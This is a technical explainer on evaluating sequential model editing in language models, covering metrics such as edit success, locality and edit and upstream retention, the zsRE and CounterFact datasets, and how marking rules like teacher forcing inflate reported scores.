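# Retention and edit success in model editing: measuring what an edited model forgets, and why continual-learning methods overfit the edits

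## Model editing and the three kinds of knowledge at stake

Model editing means changing particular facts in a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Unlike a database, which keeps each fact in its own place, a language model holds facts implicitly across many parameters, as De Cao, Aziz and Titov stressed in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021). This makes a single fact hard to find and correct.

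In an invented example, Helen Marsh worked for Norfield Bank when developers gathered a model's training text, and she has since moved to Calder Rail, but the model still answers "Norfield Bank" when asked who employs her. An edit is a requested change to one fact or answer, given as a prompt and its new correct answer. Here the prompt is "Who does Helen Marsh work for?" and the new answer is "Calder Rail". The edit should also change the answer to rephrased questions such as "Which company employs Helen Marsh?", but it should not change what the model says about Peter Oduya, who still works at Norfield Bank, or about the capital of France. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets up the problem this way, using the example of a model from 2019 that still favours Theresa May as British prime minister.

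Retraining the model on corrected text would also work, but it is expensive. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, cite the training of Meta's language model LLaMA, which took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost more than $2.4 million. That is too much to spend on a single correction like Helen Marsh's change of job. A lookup table that catches the question before the model answers it would be cheaper, but Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, point out that it fails when a user rewords the question.

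### Why changing one fact disturbs others

The simplest editor is fine-tuning, which continues training the model from its existing parameters on a small set of new examples. At each step, the training program measures the probability the model gives to the wanted answer, works out which direction to move each parameter to raise that probability, and moves it slightly that way. To correct Helen Marsh's employer, the program repeats this on one question until "Calder Rail" is the model's most probable answer. But in most networks, as Sinitsin and colleagues observe, the prediction for any single input depends on all the parameters, so these steps also change parameters that help produce the model's answer about Peter Oduya's employer.

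Fine-tuning on a single example is prone to overfitting, which means the model fits its training examples so closely that it handles other inputs badly. An edited model may answer "Calder Rail" to the exact question but "Norfield Bank" to a rewording of it, or it may start answering "Calder Rail" for people who never worked there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give a case with both faults in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. With two of the editing methods they tried, the edited model placed Curie in medicine or physics depending on how the prompt was worded, and it also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist.

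De Cao and colleagues doubted that keeping every parameter close to its old value would be enough to preserve a model's other outputs, because a network is so nonlinear that a tiny change in its parameters can alter its output on many inputs.

Continual learning, which trains a model on data that arrives over time while trying to preserve what it learned before, faced a related problem long before anyone edited language models. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network performs worse on older tasks after learning newer ones. Standard remedies include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier data, and replay, which mixes stored earlier examples into later training. Mitchell and colleagues note that continual learning usually concerns wholly new behaviours or datasets, whereas an edit concerns one fact.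 Using these remedies for editing therefore means applying methods designed for thousands of varied examples to a single sentence, where overfitting is worst.

### Editing the same model many times

Facts go on changing. After Helen Marsh's move come a new hospital director, a renamed airport and several hundred more, and a developer who wants to keep the model current will edit it again each time. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, is editing the same model many times in a row, each edit applied to the already edited model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters and $(x_t, y_t)$ for the prompt and new answer of edit number $t$, then

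$$\theta_t = \text{Edit}(\theta_{t-1}, x_t, y_t).$$

*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) specifies that the model with parameters $\theta_t$ should give the new answer for every edit so far and for equivalent inputs. On every other input, it should give the same output as the model with parameters $\theta_0$.

Three kinds of knowledge are at stake in model editing, and Hartvigsen and colleagues set a separate aim for each. The first is the fact just edited. The second is the facts edited earlier. If edit 1 changed Helen Marsh's employer, the model should still give her new employer after edits 2 to 1,000. The third is upstream knowledge, meaning everything the model knew or could do from training before any edit. This includes facts such as the capital of France and Peter Oduya's employer, and also abilities that no single question can test, such as writing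 coherent paragraphs.

The complaint that an edited model "forgets previously learned facts" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the model has lost earlier edits and again places Helen Marsh at Norfield Bank. It can also mean that the model has lost upstream knowledge and no longer gives the correct answer for the capital of France. A change of method can reduce one loss while increasing the other.

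Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to a small question-answering model, T5 with 60 million parameters, and then tested it on the edits and on 1,000 questions that represented its upstream knowledge. They used the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any edits, the model scored 0.72 on the upstream questions. After plain fine-tuning, it scored 0.82 on the edits and 0.56 upstream. When the experimenters also retrained the model periodically on all its previous edits, a simple form of replay, it scored 0.99 on the edits and 0.27 upstream. The model had lost more than half of its upstream score, but judged on the edits alone, replay would seem to have cured forgetting. Another editor in the same comparison, Defer, ended at 0.72 upstream and 0.31 on the edits. To two decimals, these are the unedited model's scores, so by this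 measure Defer preserved the old knowledge but added nothing.

The gap also appears in a newer kind of model, the diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage over several rounds. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a run of 100 edits to one such model, after which about 99% of the edits still held. Locality, the extent to which answers to chosen questions outside an edit's scope stay unchanged, fell from 100% after one edit to 67–68% by the tenth, then partly recovered to about 73% after 100. The chosen questions cover much less than all upstream knowledge, but they still revealed a loss that the score on the edits would have hidden.

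### Four families of editor

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts specialised editing methods into three families, with ordinary fine-tuning as a fourth.

- Fine-tuning editors continue ordinary training on the edits, usually in only a few layers of the network and sometimes with a cap on how far each parameter may move.
- Locate-then-edit methods, among them ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, first identify which parameters hold a fact and then compute a change to those parameters.
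- Trained editors, such as MEND and RLEdit, use a second, smaller network that has learned from practice edits how to produce the change to the main model.
- Stores outside the original weights, such as GRACE and WISE, keep the edits in an added component and bring it into play only for inputs that resemble a stored edit.

ROME deserves a little more, because so many later experiments use it. Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a memory that turns a key (a vector $k_*$ representing the subject, such as Helen Marsh) into a value (a vector $v_*$ from which later layers read off the fact). They choose a value that yields the new answer and then replace the matrix with

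$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top,$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of Wikipedia text and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The formula guarantees that the edited key now produces the new value. For all other keys it only makes the total squared disturbance as small as possible. One such disturbance may be harmless, but nothing in the formula stops hundreds of them from adding up. Meng and colleagues themselves presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, one edit at a time.

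*Transformer-Patcher* (2023), an early member of the last family, freezes all the original parameters and adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each wrong classification or wrong token.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the experiments take their edits from two datasets. One is zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a question-answering dataset built on facts from Wikipedia. Researchers later adapted it for model editing. A typical record holds a question with its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question whose answer the edit should not change. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer is 1958. The rewording is the awkward "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off ended.

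CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for their study of ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact for an editor to insert. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other organizations whose headquarters are in Ankara, including the Turkish Red Crescent. Further prompts have the model write freely about the university's surroundings, to test whether Glasgow appears there too. The dataset uses false facts because they start with a low probability, which makes a successful edit better evidence of the editor's ability. A model may already have partly learned a true fact, which would make the edit easy.

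Papers use the name zsRE for different tasks. In Meng and colleagues' version, the new answers are true. Mitchell and colleagues instead drew them from another model's highest-ranked guesses, so an edit could replace one wrong answer with another. The choice affects the scores. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tried both kinds of answer on zsRE and found that one editor succeeded about 97% of the time with plausible guesses and about 94% with correct answers.

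### From single edits to long sequences

The first studies tested edits one at a time. Sinitsin and colleagues worked mainly on image classification and translation, and in one experiment they made 1,000 independent edits to an image classifier. They distinguished their problem from continual learning by saying that their setup "is not sequential in nature". Researchers who later edited factual knowledge also tested edits one at a time. According to Hase and colleagues, the default procedure for trained editors in 2021 was to make one update, evaluate the model, undo the update and move to the next test item. Because the model never contained two edits at once, no edit could damage another.

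Hase and colleagues then applied ten updates in a row, without undoing any, before evaluating. On zsRE, the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent fell from 99% to 83%, and that of an editor trained only on single updates fell from 94% to 0.1%. The same kind of editor reached 88% when trained on runs of ten, so much of the failure came from the mismatch between training and use. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same weakness in MEND, which gradually loses its ability to edit as edits move the model's weights away from their original values. The drop also depended on the task. On true-or-false claims, which allow only two answers, ordinary fine-tuning still succeeded at least 93% of the time after ten updates.

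Later work made larger numbers of edits, though not always in sequence. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts in one batch. A batch lets the editor take all the facts into account together, while in a sequence each new edit is applied to a model that earlier edits have already changed. Even so, Hartvigsen and colleagues wrote that earlier work had largely evaluated single edits.

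Studies from 2024 found that the damage can also come suddenly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collected 107 CounterFact edits, each of which made at least one of three models collapse when ROME applied it alone. When these hard cases were applied in sequence, nearly every combination of editor and model collapsed within 60 edits. GPT-2 XL survived editing with MEMIT, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. On 107 ordinary cases, ROME and MEMIT stayed stable while fine-tuning and MEND still failed. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls edits that trigger such a collapse "disabling edits". The model immediately loses its earlier edits and its performance on other tasks, and it can no longer take new edits.

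The decline can be steep even without a sudden collapse. In *O-Edit* (2024), ROME and MEMIT coped with 200 CounterFact edits but deteriorated quickly beyond 500, and after 1,500 edits to Mistral-7B, MEMIT's success rate was roughly 20%. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern at 4,000 edits on newer models, with earlier editors losing both edits and general abilities. The 99% that survived in the diffusion model was measured after only 100 edits, so we can infer little from it about runs of this length. Fine-tuning had long been the weak baseline in such comparisons. Yang and colleagues (2025) attributed much of its poor record to the way experimenters had run it, training each edit to convergence before starting the next.

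## Choosing test questions for each kind of success

To find out whether a run of edits worked, a tester has to choose which questions to ask, which answer to accept for each, and when in the run to ask them. Two research teams can make these choices differently and still publish their results under the same name.

### Five measures

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the answer that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to prompt $x$. The original parameters are $\theta_0$, the parameters after edit $t$ are $\theta_t$, and that edit's prompt and new answer are $(x_t, y_t)$. The function $m(a, b)$ scores how well answer $a$ matches answer $b$, from 0 to 1. The run has $T$ edits.

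Edit success averages over the edited prompts, each asked straight after its own edit:

$$\text{Edit success} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),\, y_t\big).$$

Generalisation keeps the moment and the accepted answer but replaces each edited prompt with a set $R_t$ of rewordings:

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{x \in R_t} m\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),\, y_t\big).$$

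Locality uses a set $L_t$ of questions outside the edit's scope. The accepted answer is whatever the unedited model gave, right or wrong:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|L_t|}\sum_{x \in L_t} m\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),\, f_{\theta_0}(x)\big).$$

These questions must also lie outside the scope of all earlier edits. Otherwise an earlier edit that worked would count as damage.

Edit retention goes back to the earlier edited prompts once later edits are in place. After edit $t$ it is

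$$\text{Edit retention}(t) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} m\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

If Helen Marsh changes jobs again at edit 600, the tester has to drop edit 1 from this average, because "Calder Rail" is then out of date.

Upstream retention uses a fixed set $U$ of questions with their correct answers, chosen to represent upstream knowledge:

$$\text{Upstream retention}(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(x,y) \in U} m\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),\, y\big).$$

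Applied to the employer example, with Helen Marsh's move as edit 1 of 1,000, the five measures look like this:

| Measure | Sample question | When to ask | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Who does Helen Marsh work for? | After edit 1 | Calder Rail |
| Generalisation | Which company employs Helen Marsh? | After edit 1 | Calder Rail |
| Locality | Who does Peter Oduya work for? | After edit 1 | The unedited model's answer (Norfield Bank) |
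| Edit retention | Who does Helen Marsh work for? | After edit 1,000 | Calder Rail |
| Upstream retention | What is the capital of France? | After edit 1,000 | The correct answer (Paris) |

Edit success and edit retention use the same test question and expected answer, and differ only in when the model is tested. A team that applies the edit-success formula to the model at the end of a run of edits is therefore measuring edit retention. For instance, *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports "reliability" scores for models that have already been through 1,000 sequential edits.

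### What lies inside an edit's scope

Locality and generalisation both depend on where the edit's scope ends. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this boundary for its benchmark of 311,000 edits, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Helen Marsh, employer, Calder Rail). Answering a test question requires one or more triples linked in a chain. If the chain contains the whole edited triple, the question is in scope and its answer should reflect the edit. Otherwise the answer should stay as it was, even if the chain contains part of the triple.

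Under this rule, the scope extends well beyond rewordings to questions that use another name for Helen Marsh or Calder Rail, questions that compare her employer with someone else's, and questions that need a further fact, such as "In which city does Helen Marsh's employer have its headquarters?" In one benchmark record, the edit changes the discovery place of a meteorite called Alkali to Nevada, and the test question asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where Alkali was discovered. Reversed questions are also in scope, but they work best when only one subject fits. "Who works for Calder Rail?" has no single right answer because many people work there.

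Questions outside the scope can still share something with the edit:

- Where was Helen Marsh born? (same subject)
- Who does Peter Oduya work for? (same relation)
- When did Calder Rail begin trading? (same object)

A harder kind of test question arises when a relation has several correct answers. One edit in the benchmark names David Allman as a discoverer of the transitional B cell, a type of immune cell. The matching test question is which cell type Michael P. Cancro discovered. The answer should still be the transitional B cell, because adding Allman as a discoverer should not remove Cancro.

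Questions that overlap more with the edit make a stricter test. Chen and colleagues found that editors had more trouble preserving answers to questions that shared both the edit's relation and its object than to questions that shared only the object. Of the two standard datasets, CounterFact uses locality questions that share the edit's relation, while zsRE uses questions unrelated to the edit. Liu and colleagues tested MELO, an editor that keeps its edits in small added blocks of weights, on Llama 3.1 8B. After 1,000 edits, locality was 89% on zsRE and 48% on CounterFact. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the type of question may not explain the whole gap, but a locality score means little unless the reader knows how close its questions were to the edits.

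The triple rule misses some consequences of an edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. The answer to a question about the second-to-last pandemic should then become swine flu, but their editor, GRACE, leaves the old answer in place. In Wikidata's terms, this question shares only its subject with the edit, so the rule would put it outside the edit's scope. A tester who included it in a locality set would reward the editor for keeping a wrong answer.

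### Telling locality from upstream retention

Both measures concern knowledge that the edits should have left unchanged, and people often treat them as the same. The question about Peter Oduya's employer tests locality because the tester chose it for its closeness to edit 1. A general sample of upstream knowledge would include it only by chance. The edits could make the model answer that every remaining Norfield Bank employee works for Calder Rail without lowering its score on 1,000 random quiz questions.

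An unrelated quiz question, such as "What is the capital of France?", can measure either locality or upstream retention. The accepted answer is the unedited model's answer for locality and the correct answer for upstream retention. This difference matters most for questions that the model got wrong before editing. Suppose the unedited model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the edited model still answers "Sydney", the question scores 1 for locality and 0 for upstream retention. If it answers "Canberra", the scores swap. If it answers "Melbourne", both scores are 0, and upstream retention is unchanged from before the edit.

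These cases can add up without changing the upstream score. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before editing. After editing, five correct answers have become wrong, five wrong answers have become correct, and ten more wrong answers have changed to different wrong answers. Accuracy is still 70%, but only 80 of the 100 answers are the same. An unchanged upstream score therefore shows only that gains and losses balanced, not that the model's answers stayed the same.

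A question about the city where Helen Marsh's employer has its headquarters tests generalisation, because the edit should change its answer. It therefore belongs in neither $L_t$ nor $U$. A correct update would lower locality if the question were in $L_t$, and would lower upstream retention if it were in $U$ with its old answer.

### The GRACE measures

Hartvigsen and colleagues use three main measures. Their scoring function $m$ changes with the task: F1 for question answering, accuracy for classification, and perplexity for free text. Perplexity expresses how improbable the model finds a given text, so lower is better. With $f$ as the edited model, the measures are

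$$\text{ES} = m(y, \hat{y}), \qquad \text{ERR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x_i,y_i) \in D_{\text{edits}}} m\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad \text{TRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x_i,y_i) \in D_{\text{test}}} m\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Edit success (ES) compares the model's answer $\hat{y}$ with the wanted answer $y$ for one edit. The edit retention rate (ERR) is measured on the edits made so far, and the test retention rate (TRR) on the model's original test set. For the small T5 model, that test set was 1,000 random items from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. For a classifier of US Supreme Court rulings, it was 914 rulings from 1982 to 1991. For GPT-2 XL, it was 1,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of that model's training text.

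TRR measures accuracy, whereas the same paper's stated aim is unchanged behaviour, meaning that $f(x) = f_0(x)$ for everything in the training data, where $f_0$ is the unedited model. An edited model that corrects its answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" raises TRR but violates the aim.

For GPT-2 XL, the experimenters added the accurate retention rate (ARR), which comes closer to measuring locality. The edits replaced false sentences in machine-written biographies, and ARR is the model's perplexity on the sentences in those biographies that were already accurate.

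ERR on zsRE mixes edit retention with generalisation, because the 1,000 edits are 200 questions in five wordings each. An edit to one wording can restore a fact that the model had lost since an earlier wording, and an editor that generalises well has less to correct on later wordings. To separate the two, Hartvigsen and colleagues ran another experiment with 1,000 questions in ten wordings each and held out a random half of the wordings. They scored the whole holdout set after every edit, so early scores were low simply because most of the facts in it had not yet been edited.

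### The measures for continual model refinement

A year before GRACE's final publication, *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of measures for a similar problem in continual learning, which was how to keep correcting a deployed model as unfamiliar questions arrive. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained BART-base, a small language model, on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD and then gave it 100 rounds of 64 questions, increasingly from other datasets. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, so the corrections trained a reading skill more than they changed stored facts. This limits how far the results apply to model editing.

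In round $t$, the current model $f_{t-1}$ answers a set of questions $Q_t$. The ones it gets wrong form the error set $E_t$, and the method under test trains on these to produce $f_t$. Writing $Q_{<t}$ and $E_{<t}$ for all questions and errors from earlier rounds, Lin and colleagues define

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{EFR}(t) &= \text{Acc}(f_t, E_t)\\
\text{UKR}(t) &= \text{Acc}(f_t, D)\\
\text{OKR}(t) &= \text{Acc}(f_t, Q_{<t})\\
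\text{CSR}(t) &= 1 - |E_{<t}|/|Q_{<t}|\\
\text{KG}(t) &= \text{Acc}(f_t, H).
\end{aligned}$$

EFR, the error-fixing rate, is the share of current errors that the update corrects immediately. UKR, upstream knowledge retention, is accuracy on the original dataset $D$, and OKR, online knowledge retention, is accuracy on all questions from earlier rounds, $Q_{<t}$. CSR, the cumulative success rate, is the share of past questions that the model answered correctly when they first arrived, before any correction. KG, knowledge generalisation, is accuracy on a held-out set $H$ from the same sources as the stream. The experimenters calculated UKR and OKR periodically, on samples of $D$ and $Q_{<t}$, to save computation.

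They report each measure as an average over all rounds and as a final value. They also average UKR, OKR, CSR and KG into one overall score. They leave EFR out because each method has different errors to fix, so two methods' EFR scores are measured on different questions. The same problem affects any editor that works on a stream of mistakes. In the experiments for *Transformer-Patcher*, fine-tuning had to correct more mistakes than the original model made on the same data, because its updates created new ones. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' comparison on Supreme Court rulings, the number of edits ranged from 381 to 780 depending on the editor.

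### Matching the names

More recent papers add more metric names. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports efficacy, generalization and specificity, along with two retention scores. Edited Retention averages efficacy and generalization over the first 500 edits of a run, and General Retention averages F1 over six language-understanding tests. In the table, a dagger marks a metric whose name looks like a match but which measures something else.

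| Measure | Hartvigsen and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | ES | EFR | Reliability | Efficacy | Reliability† |
| Generalisation | Holdout F1 | KG† | Generality | Generalization | Generality |
| Locality | TRR† | none | Locality | Specificity† (zsRE) | Locality |
| Edit retention | ERR | OKR† | none | Edited Retention | Reliability after 1,000 edits |
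| Upstream retention | TRR | UKR | none | General Retention | General ability |

OKR and ERR are the most misleading pair because OKR covers every past question, including those the model answered correctly from the start, while ERR covers only edits. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right on arrival and needs edits for the other 400. If it later loses all 400 edits but keeps the other 600 answers, OKR is 60% and edit retention is zero. OKR also overlaps with upstream knowledge. In Lin and colleagues' main experiments, the first round consists entirely of questions like those in the original training data, and their share then falls by a tenth each round.

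KG resembles generalisation, but it is measured on new questions, whereas generalisation has to be measured on rewordings of edited ones. UKR and TRR match more closely, though UKR is defined on the data that trained the original model and TRR on test data. The replay methods in the same study also draw their stored examples from $D$, so a replayed example could reappear in the test.

It is harder to tell what specificity measures on zsRE. Wang and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the original output, which would make it locality. An unedited model must score 100% on locality, since its answers match themselves, and it does in Chen and colleagues' results. But Wang and colleagues give the unedited Llama-3-8B a specificity of 38.64% on zsRE, and 48.42% after 8,000 edits with their own method. These figures make sense only as accuracy on the unrelated questions. Scoring the unedited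 model is a quick way to tell which of the two measures a paper has used.

### What an unedited model already scores

Scoring the unedited model also gives the floor for edit retention, which is often well above zero. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiment the floor was the unedited T5's 0.31 F1 on the edit set, since F1 credits shared words and a model may know some of the answers already. MEND's ERR of 0.27 in the same comparison is therefore worse than doing nothing. A simple correction expresses the score as a share of the possible improvement:

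$$\frac{\text{edit retention} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

Fine-tuning's ERR of 0.82 then becomes $(0.82 - 0.31)/0.69 \approx 0.74$.

The floor depends on which questions enter the average. EFR has a floor of zero because its error set contains only questions that the current model has just got wrong. OKR includes questions that the model always answered correctly, and Lin and colleagues' frozen model, which received no updates, finished with 36% on it. The frozen model's overall score was 46%, partly because it kept 80% on UKR.

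An unedited model scores lower when the new answers are false. With the same strict marking on both datasets, the unedited Llama-3-8B in Wang and colleagues' tests had an Edited Retention of 38.26% on zsRE, where the new answers are true, and 1.35% on CounterFact, where they are false.

A model can also answer some generalisation questions correctly before any editing. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, whose edits state true facts, the unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.81% on the in-scope questions. After editing with GRACE, it scored 99.92% on the edits themselves and 51.89% on the in-scope questions. Without the unedited score, a reader could take 51.89% to mean that about half of the edits had generalised.

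## Deciding whether an answer counts as right or unchanged

All five measures depend on the scoring function $m$, and changing the function can change a score more than changing the editor does. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) applied two common scoring rules to the results of 1,000 CounterFact edits made to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit. Locality was 31.0% under one rule and 72.7% under the other.

### Four marking rules

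*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's institution from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For simplicity, suppose each word of the new answer is one token.

**Exact match** accepts a generated answer only if it is the same string as the reference answer. "MIT" fails.

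**Token accuracy under teacher forcing** gives partial credit. Teacher forcing means scoring each answer token while the model is shown the correct preceding tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the score is the share of positions where the model's most probable next token is the correct one:

$$\text{TokenAcc}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big].$$

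The model therefore gets the chance to predict "Institute" after "Massachusetts" even if it would never have written "Massachusetts" itself.

In **candidate comparison**, the tester computes the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers, without having it generate text. The edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. For a locality question, the old answer must be more probable. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but some testers use a per-token average instead, and the two measures can rank the answers differently when one is longer.

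**A judge model** is a second language model that labels a generated answer right or wrong, given the question and the reference answer.

The table shows marks for four invented replies to "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" The marks are based on the assumptions that the model can complete the name once it has seen "Massachusetts", and that a model answering "Stanford University" still assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

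| Generated answer | Exact match | Teacher-forced token accuracy | Candidate comparison | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Wrong | 75% | Right | Right |
| Illinois Institute of Technology | Wrong | 75% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stanford University | Wrong | 75% | Right | Wrong |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated three times | Wrong | 100% | Right | Depends on its instructions |

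A correct abbreviation, the old answer and an unrelated university all score 75% under teacher forcing. The three correct tokens show only that the model can continue the name, which it could do regardless of the question.

Teacher forcing can also overstate locality. In Liu and colleagues' example, Mike also works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and the edit should not change that. If the edited model answers "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" instead, teacher forcing still counts three of the four tokens as correct, because it supplies "Illinois" and the model then predicts "Institute of Technology". Candidate comparison would catch this error, but it would miss a change to Stanford.

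Candidate comparison also lets a model that has lost all its knowledge score about 50% by chance, because the model will still rank one of the two answers higher. In Park and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 was ruined after 1,000 edits with MEND. It generated the new answer 0.0% of the time and the correct answer to locality questions 1.3% of the time, but candidate comparison gave the same editor 52.7% for edit success and 48.4% for locality.

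### Teacher forcing against free generation

When people use a model, each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written, rather than on correct tokens supplied to it, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Teacher forcing inflates a score only when the score gives partial credit. If every token must be correct and the model always writes its most probable token, teacher forcing and free generation agree on whether the answer is correct. The model's own text matches the reference answer until its first mistake, so up to that point it receives the same input under both procedures. They differ only after a mistake, when teacher forcing replaces the wrong token with the correct one.

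In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this and other testing habits matter by comparing the usual test in editing research with one closer to ordinary question answering.

| Part of the test | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | A short instruction, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
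| End of the answer | At the reference answer's length | Where the model stops |
| Marking | Share of correct tokens | Judge model (GPT-4o-mini) |

They ran both tests on six editors and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Besides zsRE and CounterFact, they used a new dataset, QAEdit, with 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections. They made edits only for the QAEdit questions that the model had answered wrongly.

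Average edit success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. Since scores also fell sharply on the two older datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, harder questions cannot be the main cause. Generalisation fell too, for example from 79.2% to 40.0% on zsRE.

GRACE and WISE, which keep their edits outside the original weights, lost the most. With Llama-3-8B on zsRE, GRACE fell from 99.9% to 3.6% and WISE fell from 85.9% to 9.1%. ROME fell less, from 99.6% to 82.0%, and so did FT-M, a fine-tuning editor that trains on the whole new answer, which fell from 100% to 70.6%. In the realistic test, GRACE never exceeded 3.6% on any model or dataset. WISE varied more and reached 52.1% on CounterFact with Llama 2.

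Yang and colleagues' controlled experiments suggest that teacher forcing is not the main cause of this. They tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one part of the test at a time. With the question alone as the prompt, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and GRACE by less than four percentage points each, though WISE fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. With an instruction before the question, the same switch lowered scores more, with FT-M falling from 93.7% to 80.0% and GRACE from 41.2% to 3.6%. The unfamiliar prompt caused more mistakes, which teacher forcing had hidden.

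The largest losses came from letting the model decide where to stop. These are the judge model's scores for freely generated answers:

| Editor | Question alone, cut at reference length | Question alone, natural stop | With instruction, cut at reference length | With instruction, natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 20.2% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 95.4% | 47.8% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 88.6% | 46.1% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
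| GRACE | 99.2% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 70.0% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge is instructed to mark repeated answers wrong, which is reasonable for a product, but the first model had clearly learned the name. The realistic score therefore depends on both recalling the new fact and ending the answer, and a tester needs the score at both stopping points to tell which one failed.

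*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) lets the model generate freely, stops it at the reference answer's length and scores the share of correct tokens. This removes teacher forcing, the smaller source of inflation in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but keeps truncation, the larger one. Scored this way, GRACE has an edit success of 99% after 1,000 sequential zsRE edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On a similar run, Yang and colleagues measured 26.4% for GRACE under the usual editing test and 3.3% under the realistic one. Scoring can hardly explain the gap between 99% and 26.4%, since both tests truncate the answer and give partial credit, so the two teams probably also used different versions or settings of GRACE.

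After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, the realistic scores fell further, to an average of about 9% across editors and models. FT-M, the fine-tuning editor, scored far higher than the rest at 40.5%, but it lost most of the unrelated answers, with locality in the same test between 0.4% and 20.4%, depending on the model.

### What the usual locality scores measure

Locality compares the edited model with the unedited one, but many papers score locality questions against the dataset's reference answers. Liu and colleagues tested this scoring on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-5-nano as the judge, and found that only about 33% of its replies to 2,000 zsRE locality questions agreed with the reference answers.

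Exact match scored the model at only 0.5% even on the questions where it agreed with the reference, because it almost never phrased its answer as the dataset did. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on these questions and 37.6% on those where the model disagreed. With only three points between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, a tester can learn very little from this score about whether an edit has destroyed a fact.

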